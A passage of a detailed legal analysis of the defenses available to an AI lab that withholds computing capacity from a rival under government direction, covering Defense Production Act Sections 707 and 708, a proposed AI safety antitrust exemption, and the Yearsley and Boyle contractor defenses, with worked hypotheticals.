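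State antitrust law may be different. In Section 708(a), "antitrust laws" covers only federal statutes, so the section doesn't prevent the lab from using Section 707 against a damages claim under Texas antitrust law. Whether Section 707 covers such a claim depends on much the same arguments as for torts. The lab might then have a Section 707 defense to the state claim but not to the federal one, although both concerned the same refusal.

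### Fifteen thousand chips for six months

Suppose the Commerce Department finds a shortage of computing capacity for defense. On March 1 it directs the lab to withdraw 15,000 chips from two customers and use them for defense work through August. The start-up in Texas loses 12,000 chips and a drug company loses 3,000. The lab does exactly what the directive requires. The drug company loses $1 million a month and sues for breach of contract. The start-up loses $2 million a month and sues for interference with its business and for monopolization.

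The drug company's $6 million claim should fail, because everyone agrees that Section 707 covers claims of this kind. The start-up's $12 million tort claim will probably fail too, since the start-up was a customer whose supply the order displaced. Its federal antitrust claim is for the same loss, which would be tripled to $36 million. Section 707 does not protect the lab from that claim, so the lab has to show that it did not monopolize anything or find a defense outside the DPA.

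Now suppose a court declares the directive invalid on June 1, but the lab keeps using the chips for defense work until the end of August. The drug company still can't recover its losses from March to May, because the lab was then complying with an order that no court had yet struck down. It can probably recover $3 million for June through August. If the lab thinks an appeal might restore the directive, it should ask the appeals court to suspend the ruling during the appeal instead of just continuing to use the chips.

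### When the lab does more than it was told

Suppose instead that the directive is valid, but in March the lab also ends the start-up's access to its AI models, which the directive does not mention. This costs the start-up $4 million. After the directive expires at the end of August, the lab keeps the 12,000 chips for its own training runs until the end of November, which costs the start-up another $6 million.

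Neither loss results from compliance, so Section 707 would not protect the lab from a tort claim for the additional $10 million. The word "indirectly" might cover a week or two in September if the lab needed that long to move the defense work and reconnect the start-up, but it can't reasonably cover three months of commercial use. The start-up's antitrust case also gets stronger. Its total loss is now $22 million, or $66 million after tripling, and the lab can no longer attribute all of it to the government. The start-up would probably use the later conduct to argue that the lab had welcomed the directive as a chance to weaken a competitor.

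A directive that demanded 12,000 chips without naming any customer would create a harder case. If the lab took them all from the start-up, it could plausibly argue that breaking the contract resulted from compliance, since some customer had to lose chips. But the directive would not have required the lab to choose its closest competitor, and in the tort case the start-up would sue over that choice. The lab could reduce the risk by spreading the loss across its customers in proportion to what each rents. If officials want the start-up to bear the whole loss, the lab should ask them to say so in the directive before it moves any chips.

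## Government-sponsored agreements between competitors: Section 708

Section 708 is the only part of the Defense Production Act that protects companies from antitrust claims. It lets the government sponsor an agreement among competitors and gives companies that follow the agreement a defense against those claims. This is the clearest federal route to protection for a joint denial. But the procedure is slow and mostly public, and the government has used it to increase supplies, not to cut a company off.

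Under the original 1950 act, the President could approve voluntary programs, and companies' actions under those programs were exempt from antitrust law. Congress replaced that power with the present procedure in 1975. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) point out in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* that the antitrust protection is permanent, so it will survive if most of the act lapses on December 11.

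### From a finding of need to an approved agreement

Section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558 in the U.S. Code) covers voluntary agreements and "plans of action", which are documents setting out how the participants will carry out an existing agreement. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The President finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He can delegate this power only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
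2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so.
3. Unless the agency already has rules for such agreements, the official issues them after public comment and with the Attorney General's approval. They take effect at least 30 days after publication.
4. The official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, its official gazette, and keeps a verbatim transcript. Outsiders can submit written views, and can attend unless the subject is one that agencies may discuss in private, such as classified information or trade secrets.
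5. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. He publishes that finding.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General renew their findings. Until then, a federal employee attends the participants' meetings, and the participants keep records for the government to inspect. The official or the Attorney General can end the agreement at any time.

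The FTC must be consulted but has no veto. When an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the official can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the notices later if the President personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must still make his finding about alternatives.

The White House officials who asked three companies to stop supplying the start-up in Texas followed none of these steps. White House advisers generally do not need Senate confirmation, so they probably could not have started the procedure.

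### What the companies gain and what they must prove

A participant has a defense to any civil or criminal action under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State". Unlike Section 707, this defense clearly covers state antitrust claims, and it should also defeat a rival's request for an injunction. It protects the talks as well as the agreement, which matters if the companies negotiate for months and the Attorney General then refuses to approve the agreement.

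The company has to prove that the President or his delegate initiated the agreement, and that it followed the agreement's terms and complied with Section 708 and the rules under it. It must also show that the government "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. Congress added that phrase in 1991, and it closely resembles the supervision condition in *Midcal*. A federal official who approves an agreement and then ignores it may therefore leave the companies as exposed as the title insurers were in *Ticor*.

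The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Before 1991 the company had to prove its own good faith, so the current rule is better for defendants. It is unclear whether the wording covers a lab that joined an agreement mainly to hurt a competitor, because wanting to hurt a competitor is not quite the same as wanting to break the law. A court might treat the two as equivalent if the lab's executives knew that the security reasons were a pretext.

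Section 708 gives companies a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. It also lacks the clause in Section 707 that protects a company when a court later declares an order invalid. Participants in an agreement must show that the government approved it "in accordance with this section". If the Attorney General never published his finding, the start-up could argue that the companies had no defense, even though the Attorney General made the mistake.

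Section 708 provides a separate defense to claims for breach of contract. It applies only if action under the government-sponsored agreement during an emergency was the predominant cause of the breach, and it does not release the company from any legal duty to limit the customer's loss. In a joint denial, that duty would defeat the purpose of the agreement if the applicable law required a cloud provider to help the start-up find other computing capacity.

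Section 708 provides no defense to torts such as interference with the start-up's business. Section 707 would probably not provide one either, because a company that joins a voluntary agreement is not complying with an order. Section 708 also does not protect an intrusion from claims under computer crime law, which is not antitrust law.

### Pandemic supplies and nuclear fuel

In the spring of 2020, hospitals were competing for masks, gowns and ventilators. That April the Justice Department told five large medical distributors (McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein) that it did not intend to challenge their joint work with the government on supplies, but it did not give them immunity from the antitrust laws.

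A voluntary agreement under Section 708 followed on August 17, 2020, sponsored by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and open to manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies. Its first plan of action, in December 2020, covered protective equipment, and later plans covered drugs, diagnostic tests and medical gases. Participants shared information about supply and demand so that goods could reach the places that needed them most.

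The Congressional Research Service describes FEMA's use of the act during the pandemic as sometimes novel, and reports that FEMA itself thought it may have had too few trained staff. The procedure can also be slow, even in a national emergency. The agreement took effect about five months after the first shutdowns.

The Energy Department's nuclear fuel consortium has longer-term aims. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies, partly to reduce American dependence on foreign enriched uranium. The department announced the consortium that August and planned a first meeting for October. It invited companies from every stage of the fuel supply chain, from uranium mining to spent fuel recycling. Members were to plan how to expand domestic capacity, and Trump had also mentioned joint purchases of enriched uranium in his order. Competitors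 that buy together would ordinarily worry about antitrust claims from the sellers.

Both agreements are useful precedents for an AI agreement to share scarce chips or security research. They give very little support to an agreement to jointly deny something to a named company, because neither had that purpose.

### The exemption for sharing cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 takes a much simpler approach. It lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another prevent or investigate them, without violating antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. They don't need approval, and no federal official has to be present. Two AI labs could use the exemption to warn each other about hackers who had attacked both.

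The simpler procedure gives narrower protection. The 2015 act expressly does not permit price fixing, dividing a market, monopolization or boycotts. The lab could tell a cloud provider that an intruder was working from the start-up's accounts, but the exemption would not cover an agreement between the two companies to stop dealing with the start-up.

The 2015 act lapsed for some weeks in the fall of 2025 and has since depended on temporary extensions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that the latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026, the same day most of the DPA expires. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035.

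### A proposed exemption for AI safety cooperation

In early December 2026, no antitrust exemption specifically for safety cooperation between AI labs was in force, but members of both parties had proposed one. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in defense legislation earlier in the year.

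On July 23, Latta, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, and Representative George Whitesides introduced the idea as a separate bill. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the Senate version as referred to the Judiciary Committee. A summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), emphasizes distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. According to the summary, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

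The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes well beyond distillation. The risks it covers include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control or improves itself dangerously. It would exempt two activities:

- exchanging information or assistance about such a risk, in good faith and exclusively for security purposes;
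- agreeing to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, exclusively to reduce such risks, after written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

"Exclusively" allows an insubstantial part of the activity to have other purposes. A company that relies on the exemption must prove its good faith and its purpose, but it does not need anyone's approval. Rivals can read about Section 708 agreements in the Federal Register. Because the notice under this bill stays secret, a rival might learn of an agreement only when its supplies stopped.

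The sponsors' summary says boycotts would remain illegal, but the bill's text does not fully support this. Its boycott clause applies only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreements to limit AI, and those agreements do not have to concern the companies' own systems. The directed lab, the chip maker and the cloud provider could therefore notify the Justice Department that they will withhold chips from the start-up to limit its "training". On a literal reading, the exemption might cover them.

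The start-up would have two good answers. The first is that the sponsors seem to have been thinking of developers that hold back their own models. A press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), refers to delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models and says the bill protects against anticompetitive behavior. The second, stronger answer is that the lab would have to prove that removing a close competitor was at most an insubstantial part of its purpose, which would be hard if its executives had ever discussed the start-up's customers. The chip maker could prove this more easily because it would be giving up sales. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exemption to the companies' own AI systems.

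The government also has less power to object under the July text than under the June one. The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required the companies to notify the FTC as well, and let either agency remove the exemption by determining that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, harm to competition is no longer enough by itself, but the Attorney General can get an injunction if the companies fail to prove their good faith and purpose, or if he shows that their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall.

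### The September proposal to slow down

The debate became more heated on September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow their progress together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and thought the government should mediate or "at least enable" talks between the labs.

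Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to a slowdown that makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

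The companies may well argue that public statements of support are not an agreement. If the court finds that they did agree, Section 708 does not give them a defense, because a chief executive's essay is not an agreement "initiated by the President".

Critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration holds a similar view, that the companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity.

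Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many would welcome guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that ordinary antitrust analysis is adequate and that agencies could supplement it. They could do so with business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One respondent pointed to a long history of anticompetitive industry standards that companies justified as safety measures. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks the existing routes leave labs more room than the debate suggests.

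Guidance may be enough for sharing test results or setting a technical standard, but it is much weaker protection for an agreement to slow down. Another respondent observed that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. A business review letter is another promise not to enforce, so it would not have stopped the subscribers in California from suing.

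### Could the government approve a joint denial?

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce wants the lab, the chip maker and the cloud provider to stop supplying the start-up, and decides to use Section 708 properly. The section does not forbid boycotts. Until 2009 it tied voluntary agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding supply beyond essential civilian demand. Congress then replaced those purposes with the broader one of helping to "provide for the national defense". An agreement to withhold chips could fit those words if officials had good evidence that the start-up's next system was a military danger.

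The main obstacle would be getting the Attorney General to find that the agreement's purpose could not be achieved in another way. The government might achieve it by restricting the start-up's training run directly, or by asking the start-up to join an agreement on security tests. The Attorney General would have to explain why neither would work, and the start-up could send him its own evidence. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, and a group of one developer and its suppliers may not be.

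An agreement that names one rival could therefore legally be approved, but approval is unlikely. The companies would have a better chance with a general rule, such as withholding large amounts of computing capacity from any developer that fails a government safety test. The rule would have to apply to the directed lab as well, and officials would have to judge the results.

Even an approved denial would protect the companies only while it was in effect. Suppose talks begin on April 1, the agreement takes effect on June 1, and the Attorney General ends it on September 30. The companies withhold chips from April 1 to October 31, which costs the start-up $4 million a month. They have a defense for June through September. They probably have none for April and May, because cutting off a customer is not part of developing an agreement, and they have none for October. If the start-up wins on those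 three months, it would be awarded $36 million, triple its $12 million loss.

### A pause that binds only those who sign

Now suppose the lab and two other developers agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. They deny nothing to the start-up, which can carry on and may even gain customers. The agreement is still a serious antitrust risk because competitors are jointly limiting what they produce. But the likely plaintiffs are customers like the subscribers in California, whose harm is harder to measure than the loss of 12,000 chips.

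The government could approve this pause more easily under Section 708. The Attorney General could cite evidence that the obvious alternative, each company stopping by itself, doesn't work. In July 2026, according to Huamani, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Officials would still have to explain how the pause helps national defense if the start-up and Chinese developers don't pause.

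The pause also fits the proposed AI bill much better than the joint denial does, because the companies would be limiting their own training. If the bill became law, they could begin the pause once they notified the Justice Department, but they would have to prove their purpose if a customer sued.

If the signatories worried that outsiders would overtake them, they might add a clause against supplying chips to any developer that refused to join. That clause would turn the pause into a joint denial of chips to the start-up. The Attorney General would then have to find that the pause could not reasonably work without the clause.

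## Acts the federal government authorized and directed: the Yearsley defense

A company working under a federal contract may have a defense that does not come from any act of Congress. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor does not have to pay for harm it causes by doing what the government validly authorized and directed. The defense does not require an order under the Defense Production Act, but unlike Section 707 of that act, it does not protect a company when a court later finds its instructions invalid. After *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), if a court wrongly rejects the defense before trial, the contractor will usually have to go through the trial before it can appeal.

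### The farm on the Missouri River

Under a 1927 act of Congress, the government hired a construction company to make the Missouri River easier to navigate. The company built two dikes upstream of the Yearsleys' land in Nebraska and a third opposite it. According to Chief Justice Hughes's opinion for the Supreme Court, the dikes pushed the current away from the Iowa shore until it had carried away perhaps 95 acres of their land. The company also ran its steamboats' paddle wheels to strengthen the current, but this only hastened erosion that would have happened anyway.

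*Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2025), which Sauer, Shumate and colleagues filed in *GEO Group*, explains that the government's contract specifications set in advance how far the land was to wash away.

The Yearsleys sued the company and won at trial, but lost on appeal and in the Supreme Court. Hughes wrote that courts had held government agents liable either because the agent had exceeded his authority or because the government had not validly conferred it. Neither ground applied here. Nobody disputed that the government had authorized and directed all the work, and Congress had the constitutional power to improve the river.

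The Yearsleys also objected that the Constitution forbids the government to take property without just compensation. Hughes replied that if this was a taking, the government had implicitly promised to pay for it, and the Yearsleys could sue in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States. That remedy replaced any claim against the contractor. He compared it to a patent statute under which an inventor recovers from the government, not the contractor, when a contractor uses the invention in government work.

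The rule seems fair if the party that decided to flood the land pays the owner. But the ruling protected the contractor even though the Yearsleys may have had no claim against the government either. The government argued that there had been no taking, and the appeals court agreed. Hughes left that question undecided and noted that nobody claimed the contractor would be liable if there had been no taking.

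A start-up that loses its computing capacity could easily end up in that position. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year. A customer who had contracted to buy some of that steel got no compensation, because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it over. A court that sees no remedy against the government might look harder at whether the instructions the lab received were valid.

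### Text messages for the Navy

A contractor can lose the defense by ignoring one condition of its authorization. Justice Ginsburg's opinion in *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Jose Gomez* (2016) concerned an advertising agency that ran recruiting campaigns for the Navy. The Navy approved the agency's proposal to text young adults, on condition that the messages went only to people who had agreed to receive such solicitations. A subcontractor drew up the list and in May 2006 sent the message to more than 100,000 phones. One belonged to Jose Gomez, who was nearly 40 and said he had never agreed to receive such messages.

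Gomez sued for himself and other recipients under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which provides $500 for each unlawful message and lets a court triple the award for knowing or willful violations. If none of the recipients had consented, the agency would have faced claims of at least $50 million, or $150 million if tripled.

The agency argued that it shared the Navy's own immunity. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that no derivative immunity protects a contractor that violates "both federal law and the Government's explicit instructions". The agency could still be liable even though its subcontractor had sent the messages, and a directed lab might likewise have to answer for a reseller that cuts off the wrong customer. The Navy had also relied on the agency's assurance that the list complied. If officials approve an action because of a contractor's mistaken assurance, their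 approval may not cover what the contractor then does.

In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez*, Justice Ginsburg did not object that the advertising agency had proposed the campaign itself, so the Yearsley defense probably doesn't require the idea to come from the government. However, a lab that asked for a contract term would have a weaker case under the antitrust reasoning in *Otter Tail*.

### Work rules at a detention center

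GEO Group runs a private detention center in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, who was detained there in 2014, challenged two of its policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, under penalty of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under the other, GEO paid detainees $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. According to the opinion on FindLaw, both policies reduced GEO's labor costs. Menocal alleged that the first violated the federal ban on forced labor and that the second unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law. The two classes in the case total about 60,000 detainees, as Atkinson reported in *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026).

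GEO answered that ICE had authorized and directed both policies in its contract. In 2022 the trial judge rejected this defense, finding nothing in the contract that instructed GEO to adopt them. The judge concluded that GEO had developed the policies independently and had "far exceeded its contractual obligations".

GEO disputes this finding. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, its lawyer, Dominic Draye, said that the government runs the same programs in its own facilities, that it supplied the scale of penalties, and that Congress appropriates exactly the stipend GEO pays (transcript of *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Alejandro Menocal, et al*, 2025). The dispute may depend on small points of wording. Sauer and colleagues mention the questions of whether the "living area" that detainees must clean includes common areas and whether the contract forbids GEO to pay more than $1.

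The Supreme Court took the case only to decide whether GEO could appeal before trial, so it did not review the finding. The government opposed GEO on the timing of the appeal but did not endorse the finding. The government's lawyer said that if the issue had been whether GEO could use the defense at all, "we might well be on the other side of the lectern" (Bloomberg Government's *Justices Doubt Timing of Immunity Appeal in GEO Wage Case*).

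### A defense, not an immunity

A party can ordinarily appeal only after a final judgment. *Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan Corp.* (1949) allows an earlier appeal from an order that conclusively settles an issue, if the issue is separate from the merits and an appeal after judgment would come too late to protect the right. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, dismissed GEO's appeal because the *Yearsley* issue overlapped with the merits. The Supreme Court affirmed on February 25, 2026, but on the ground that an appeal after judgment would not come too late.

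Justice Kagan reasoned that a contractor meets the Yearsley conditions only if it has acted lawfully, so a contractor invoking Yearsley is raising an ordinary defense. If a trial court wrongly rejects that defense, an appeals court can still correct the error by reversing the final judgment.

In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, GEO's lawyers Schipma, Negron and colleagues (2025) had argued that contractors, like government employees, should be able to appeal immediately when a court denies them immunity. Government employees can do this when they are denied qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court had extended qualified immunity to a private lawyer working for a city. The weakness in GEO's comparison is that qualified immunity can protect someone who broke the law, whereas Yearsley, on Kagan's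 reading, cannot.

All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal, but two wrote separately. Justice Thomas agreed that Yearsley provides a defense but did not join the part of the opinion on when judges may allow early appeals. He thinks the *Cohen* doctrine conflicts with Congress's power over appeals, and that new exceptions should come from Congress or from formal court rules.

Justice Alito would have asked whether delaying the appeal threatens an important public interest. He considered the separation of powers, the dignity of the government and the danger that lawsuits would make contractors timid, and found none of them weighty enough in this case. He called the majority's focus on lawfulness "oversimplified", since qualified immunity often depends on whether the defendant broke the law, yet is still an immunity. This criticism has some force, but it doesn't help contractors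 much because Alito reached the same result under his own test.

*How Justices GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation* notes that the Court also left open whether contractors can claim qualified immunity. Even if they can, the directed lab may not benefit, because that immunity generally protects individuals, not companies. The lab's engineers might have a better claim to it.

### What a contractor pays for the delay

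Menocal sued in October 2014, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. A later appeal lasted more than three years before the Supreme Court held that GEO could not bring it. The case returned to the trial court in 2026 with the main claims still undecided.

The new rule makes the most difference in the Second, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, which had let contractors appeal immediately when a court denied the defense. Using the hypothetical legal costs from the first example, a lab in those circuits that was wrongly denied the defense after the exchange of evidence could previously have corrected the error for a total of $13 million. It now has to spend $26 million, and its executives have to decide whether to settle while a jury verdict is still possible.

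Few cases seem to be affected. By GEO's count, the Second and Eleventh Circuits had heard no early appeals of this kind since they began allowing them in 2008 and 2007, respectively, and the Sixth had heard two. The government added that none of the contractors in the appeals GEO cited as examples turned out to be entitled to the protection. Both sides had reasons to present the figures this way, since GEO wanted to show that early appeals would not overwhelm the courts, and the government wanted to show that they rarely help.

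The government also suggested that contractors could include the risk of lawsuits in their prices. Draye told Justice Barrett that procurement rules exclude many litigation costs and that hiding them in overhead could amount to fraud. When Justice Kagan pressed him, he conceded that some contracts might allow for part of the risk.

An early appeal is still possible if the trial judge certifies that the case depends on an important and debatable question of law, and the appeals court agrees to hear it. Sauer and colleagues urged judges to stay open to such appeals. A good candidate for certification is the question of whether a statute lets the Defense Department direct a company to cut off a customer. Whether the lab followed the department's instructions is a question of fact, so the judge would probably leave it for trial.

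### When the instruction is itself unlawful

If a contractor follows its instructions exactly but the official had no authority to give them, whether the contractor still has a defense depends on what "validly conferred" means.

GEO took the phrase from Hughes's explanation that the work had to be "within the constitutional power of Congress". On this reading, a court asks only whether Congress could have had the work done. Draye gave the example of a Navy order to text every American between 18 and 24, with or without consent. He argued that Congress could lawfully have sent those texts, so a contractor that sent them on the Navy's orders would be protected, even though following the order meant violating the telephone statute. He relied on *Cunningham v. General Dynamics* (2018), in which the Fourth Circuit protected a contractor that, by his account, had followed such an instruction while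 signing people up for health insurance.

The government explained the defense through the law of agency. Someone who has a legal privilege to do an act can usually have an agent do it. For example, if a sheriff may lawfully arrest a suspect, a bystander who helps at the sheriff's request also acts lawfully. But a sheriff with no right to make the arrest has no privilege to pass on. On this view, a contractor is protected only within the government's lawful authority, and the contractor bears the risk that the government exceeded that authority, even if its limits were unclear.

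At oral argument, several justices doubted GEO's reading. Justice Jackson asked whether Congress can instruct contractors to do something unlawful. Justice Sotomayor imagined a law that barred everyone, including the military, from sending texts. She did not think a military order to send them could then give a contractor immunity.

The Court's opinion supports the government's reading. Kagan wrote that the protection "runs out" when a contractor acted under an illegal authorization or exceeded a legal one. GEO could call this a passing remark in a case about appeals, but the result depended on it. If *Yearsley* protected unlawful conduct, it would have looked like an immunity under the majority's own test. This makes it hard to defend the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in *Cunningham* that an immunity limited to lawful conduct would be pointless.

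Sincere reliance on an official is therefore not enough to protect the directed lab. The lab would be in a similar position to Captain Little, who followed the Navy Secretary's instructions and still owed damages because the instructions went beyond the statute. Before the lab acts on an instruction, its lawyers need to find the statute that authorizes it.

### Can Yearsley defeat an antitrust claim?

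The defense applies easily to state tort claims, because state law cannot hold a contractor liable for an act that Congress has validly authorized. It is harder to apply to claims under a federal statute, because an agency cannot validly authorize what Congress has forbidden.

Neither of the two recent Supreme Court cases excludes federal claims from the Yearsley defense. The texts in *Campbell-Ewald* allegedly violated a federal statute, and the Court rejected the contractor's argument because the contractor had departed from its instructions, not because Yearsley is limited to state law. In *GEO Group*, the contractor also raised the defense against the federal forced-labor claim. But neither case involved antitrust law, and neither contractor succeeded.

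The Sherman Act does not apply to the United States, so the directed lab would argue that if the government may lawfully deny computing capacity to a start-up, it may also hire a company to do so. The government's brief gives this argument some support, since it describes Yearsley as letting the government authorize contractors to do what it could lawfully do itself.

A better reply for the start-up is that the exemption belongs to the government because it is the government. The exemption is much like an immunity, and Sauer and colleagues stress that immunities are generally not transferable. A sheriff's power to arrest is different because the law allows others to help him use it. Under *Otter Tail*, contracting officers also cannot exempt anyone from the Act.

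Schipma and colleagues criticized the government's theory because the agency rules the government cites concern only torts. They made this point for a different purpose, but it gives the start-up another argument. If the defense does rest on those rules, a plaintiff could argue that it does not cover antitrust claims.

The lab's position would be much stronger if a statute let the agency control the supply of computing capacity, not just buy it. The agency's direction would then be part of a program that Congress had chosen, and the lab could combine Yearsley with *Name.Space*, in which the Second Circuit shielded a contractor from liability for a refusal the government had compelled. Without such a statute, the antitrust claim would probably continue even if Yearsley defeated the tort claim.

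### A cut-off that the contract specifies

Suppose the Defense Department signs a contract to use 12,000 of the lab's chips from March through August. The contract requires the lab to take all of them from the start-up in Texas. The lab does so on March 1, and the start-up sues for interference with its business and for monopolization.

The lab has clearly stayed within its instructions. Its choice of the order in which to disconnect the servers doesn't matter, just as the river contractor's use of its paddle wheels didn't matter. But if the lab disconnected the start-up ten days early, it could not safely argue that it had only sped up something that would have happened anyway, because the contract set a date.

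The harder issue is whether the department had valid authority. It can buy computing services, so the lab has a good defense to the tort claim if the department needs the chips for its own work. The clause that singles out the start-up needs further justification, since buying a service does not ordinarily include choosing which of the seller's customers will lose it. A technical reason would help, such as the start-up's chips being the only ones in a secure building. If the department leaves the chips idle because it only wants the start-up to stop, the purchase looks like a pretext, and the lab would need a statute that authorizes the department to deny the start-up the chips.

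### A cut-off at the lab's discretion

Now suppose the contract only requires the lab to "take reasonable steps to keep computing capacity from unsafe developers". The lab reviews 20 customers and decides three are unsafe. It cuts off the start-up, which is its closest competitor, and lets the other two continue with extra monitoring.

This is very close to the trial judge's view of GEO's work rules. The government set a general task, and the company chose a way of performing it that served its own interests. The lab might prove that the contract permitted the cut-off, but the contract did not direct it. The defense would probably fail against both claims, even if the department had valid authority to impose the general duty.

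Courts have not settled how much discretion a contractor may have. According to GEO, the trial judge followed a narrow test that the Ninth Circuit applied in *Cabalce v. Thomas E. Blanchard & Associates* (2015) and that three other circuits have rejected. Under that test, a contractor qualifies only if it had no discretion over the design of the work and completely followed the government's specifications. The Supreme Court did not choose between the tests. A court using a looser test might allow the lab some discretion over how to carry out a cut-off, but the lab here also decided whom to cut off.

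The lab could strengthen its position by sending the department a specific plan and waiting for written approval, as the Navy's advertising agency did. The approval would then cover the named start-up, if the department had the power to give it. But the plan would have to be accurate. If the department approved cutting off only developers that failed a safety test, and the lab reported a failure when the start-up had passed, the cut-off would fall outside the approval, much as the text to Gomez fell outside the Navy's.

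## The government contractor defense against state tort claims: Boyle and Hencely

A company that followed the federal government's specifications may be able to use the Boyle defense, also called the government contractor defense, against state tort claims. The defense relies on preemption, meaning that a court sets aside the state's rule because it conflicts with a federal decision. *Yearsley*, by contrast, protects a contractor because it shares in the government's lawful authority. From the 1990s, lower courts widened the Boyle defense until, in some parts of the country, it covered almost anything a military contractor did in a war zone. The Supreme Court ended that expansion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided on April 22, 2026. The directed lab would be most likely to need the defense after an intrusion, because damaging a rival's computers is a tort.

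### The escape hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, its pilot, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. The emergency hatch opened outward, and water pressure kept it from opening. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies. He argued that under Virginia tort law the hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward.

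No statute protected Sikorsky. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that federal law could displace the father's claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) describes the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", judges may displace state law even though Congress has not told them to. Liability arising from federal procurement contracts is one such area.
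2. A federal interest is not enough by itself. State law must also be in "significant conflict" with it.
3. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' torts, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that the law leaves to officials' judgment.
4. Selecting a design for military equipment is a choice of that kind, so the act would bar a suit against the government over the hatch.
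5. A suit against the manufacturer would have much the same effect, because the manufacturer would pass the cost on to the government.
6. State law therefore has to yield where it would make a manufacturer pay for the government's own choice of design.

The fifth step is the weakest because almost any burden on a contractor raises the government's costs, and the Court has let states tax contractors since the 1930s despite that objection. The argument is more convincing if the cost results from one particular government decision, as it did with the hatch.

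To identify such decisions, the Court adopted a test that some lower courts already used. State law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved "reasonably precise specifications";
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

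The first two conditions ensure that a government official, and not just the manufacturer, considered the feature that caused the harm. The Court added the third because a manufacturer might otherwise keep quiet about a risk to avoid losing the contract. The Court sent the case back without ruling for Sikorsky, so that the appeals court could clarify whether it had properly reviewed the evidence.

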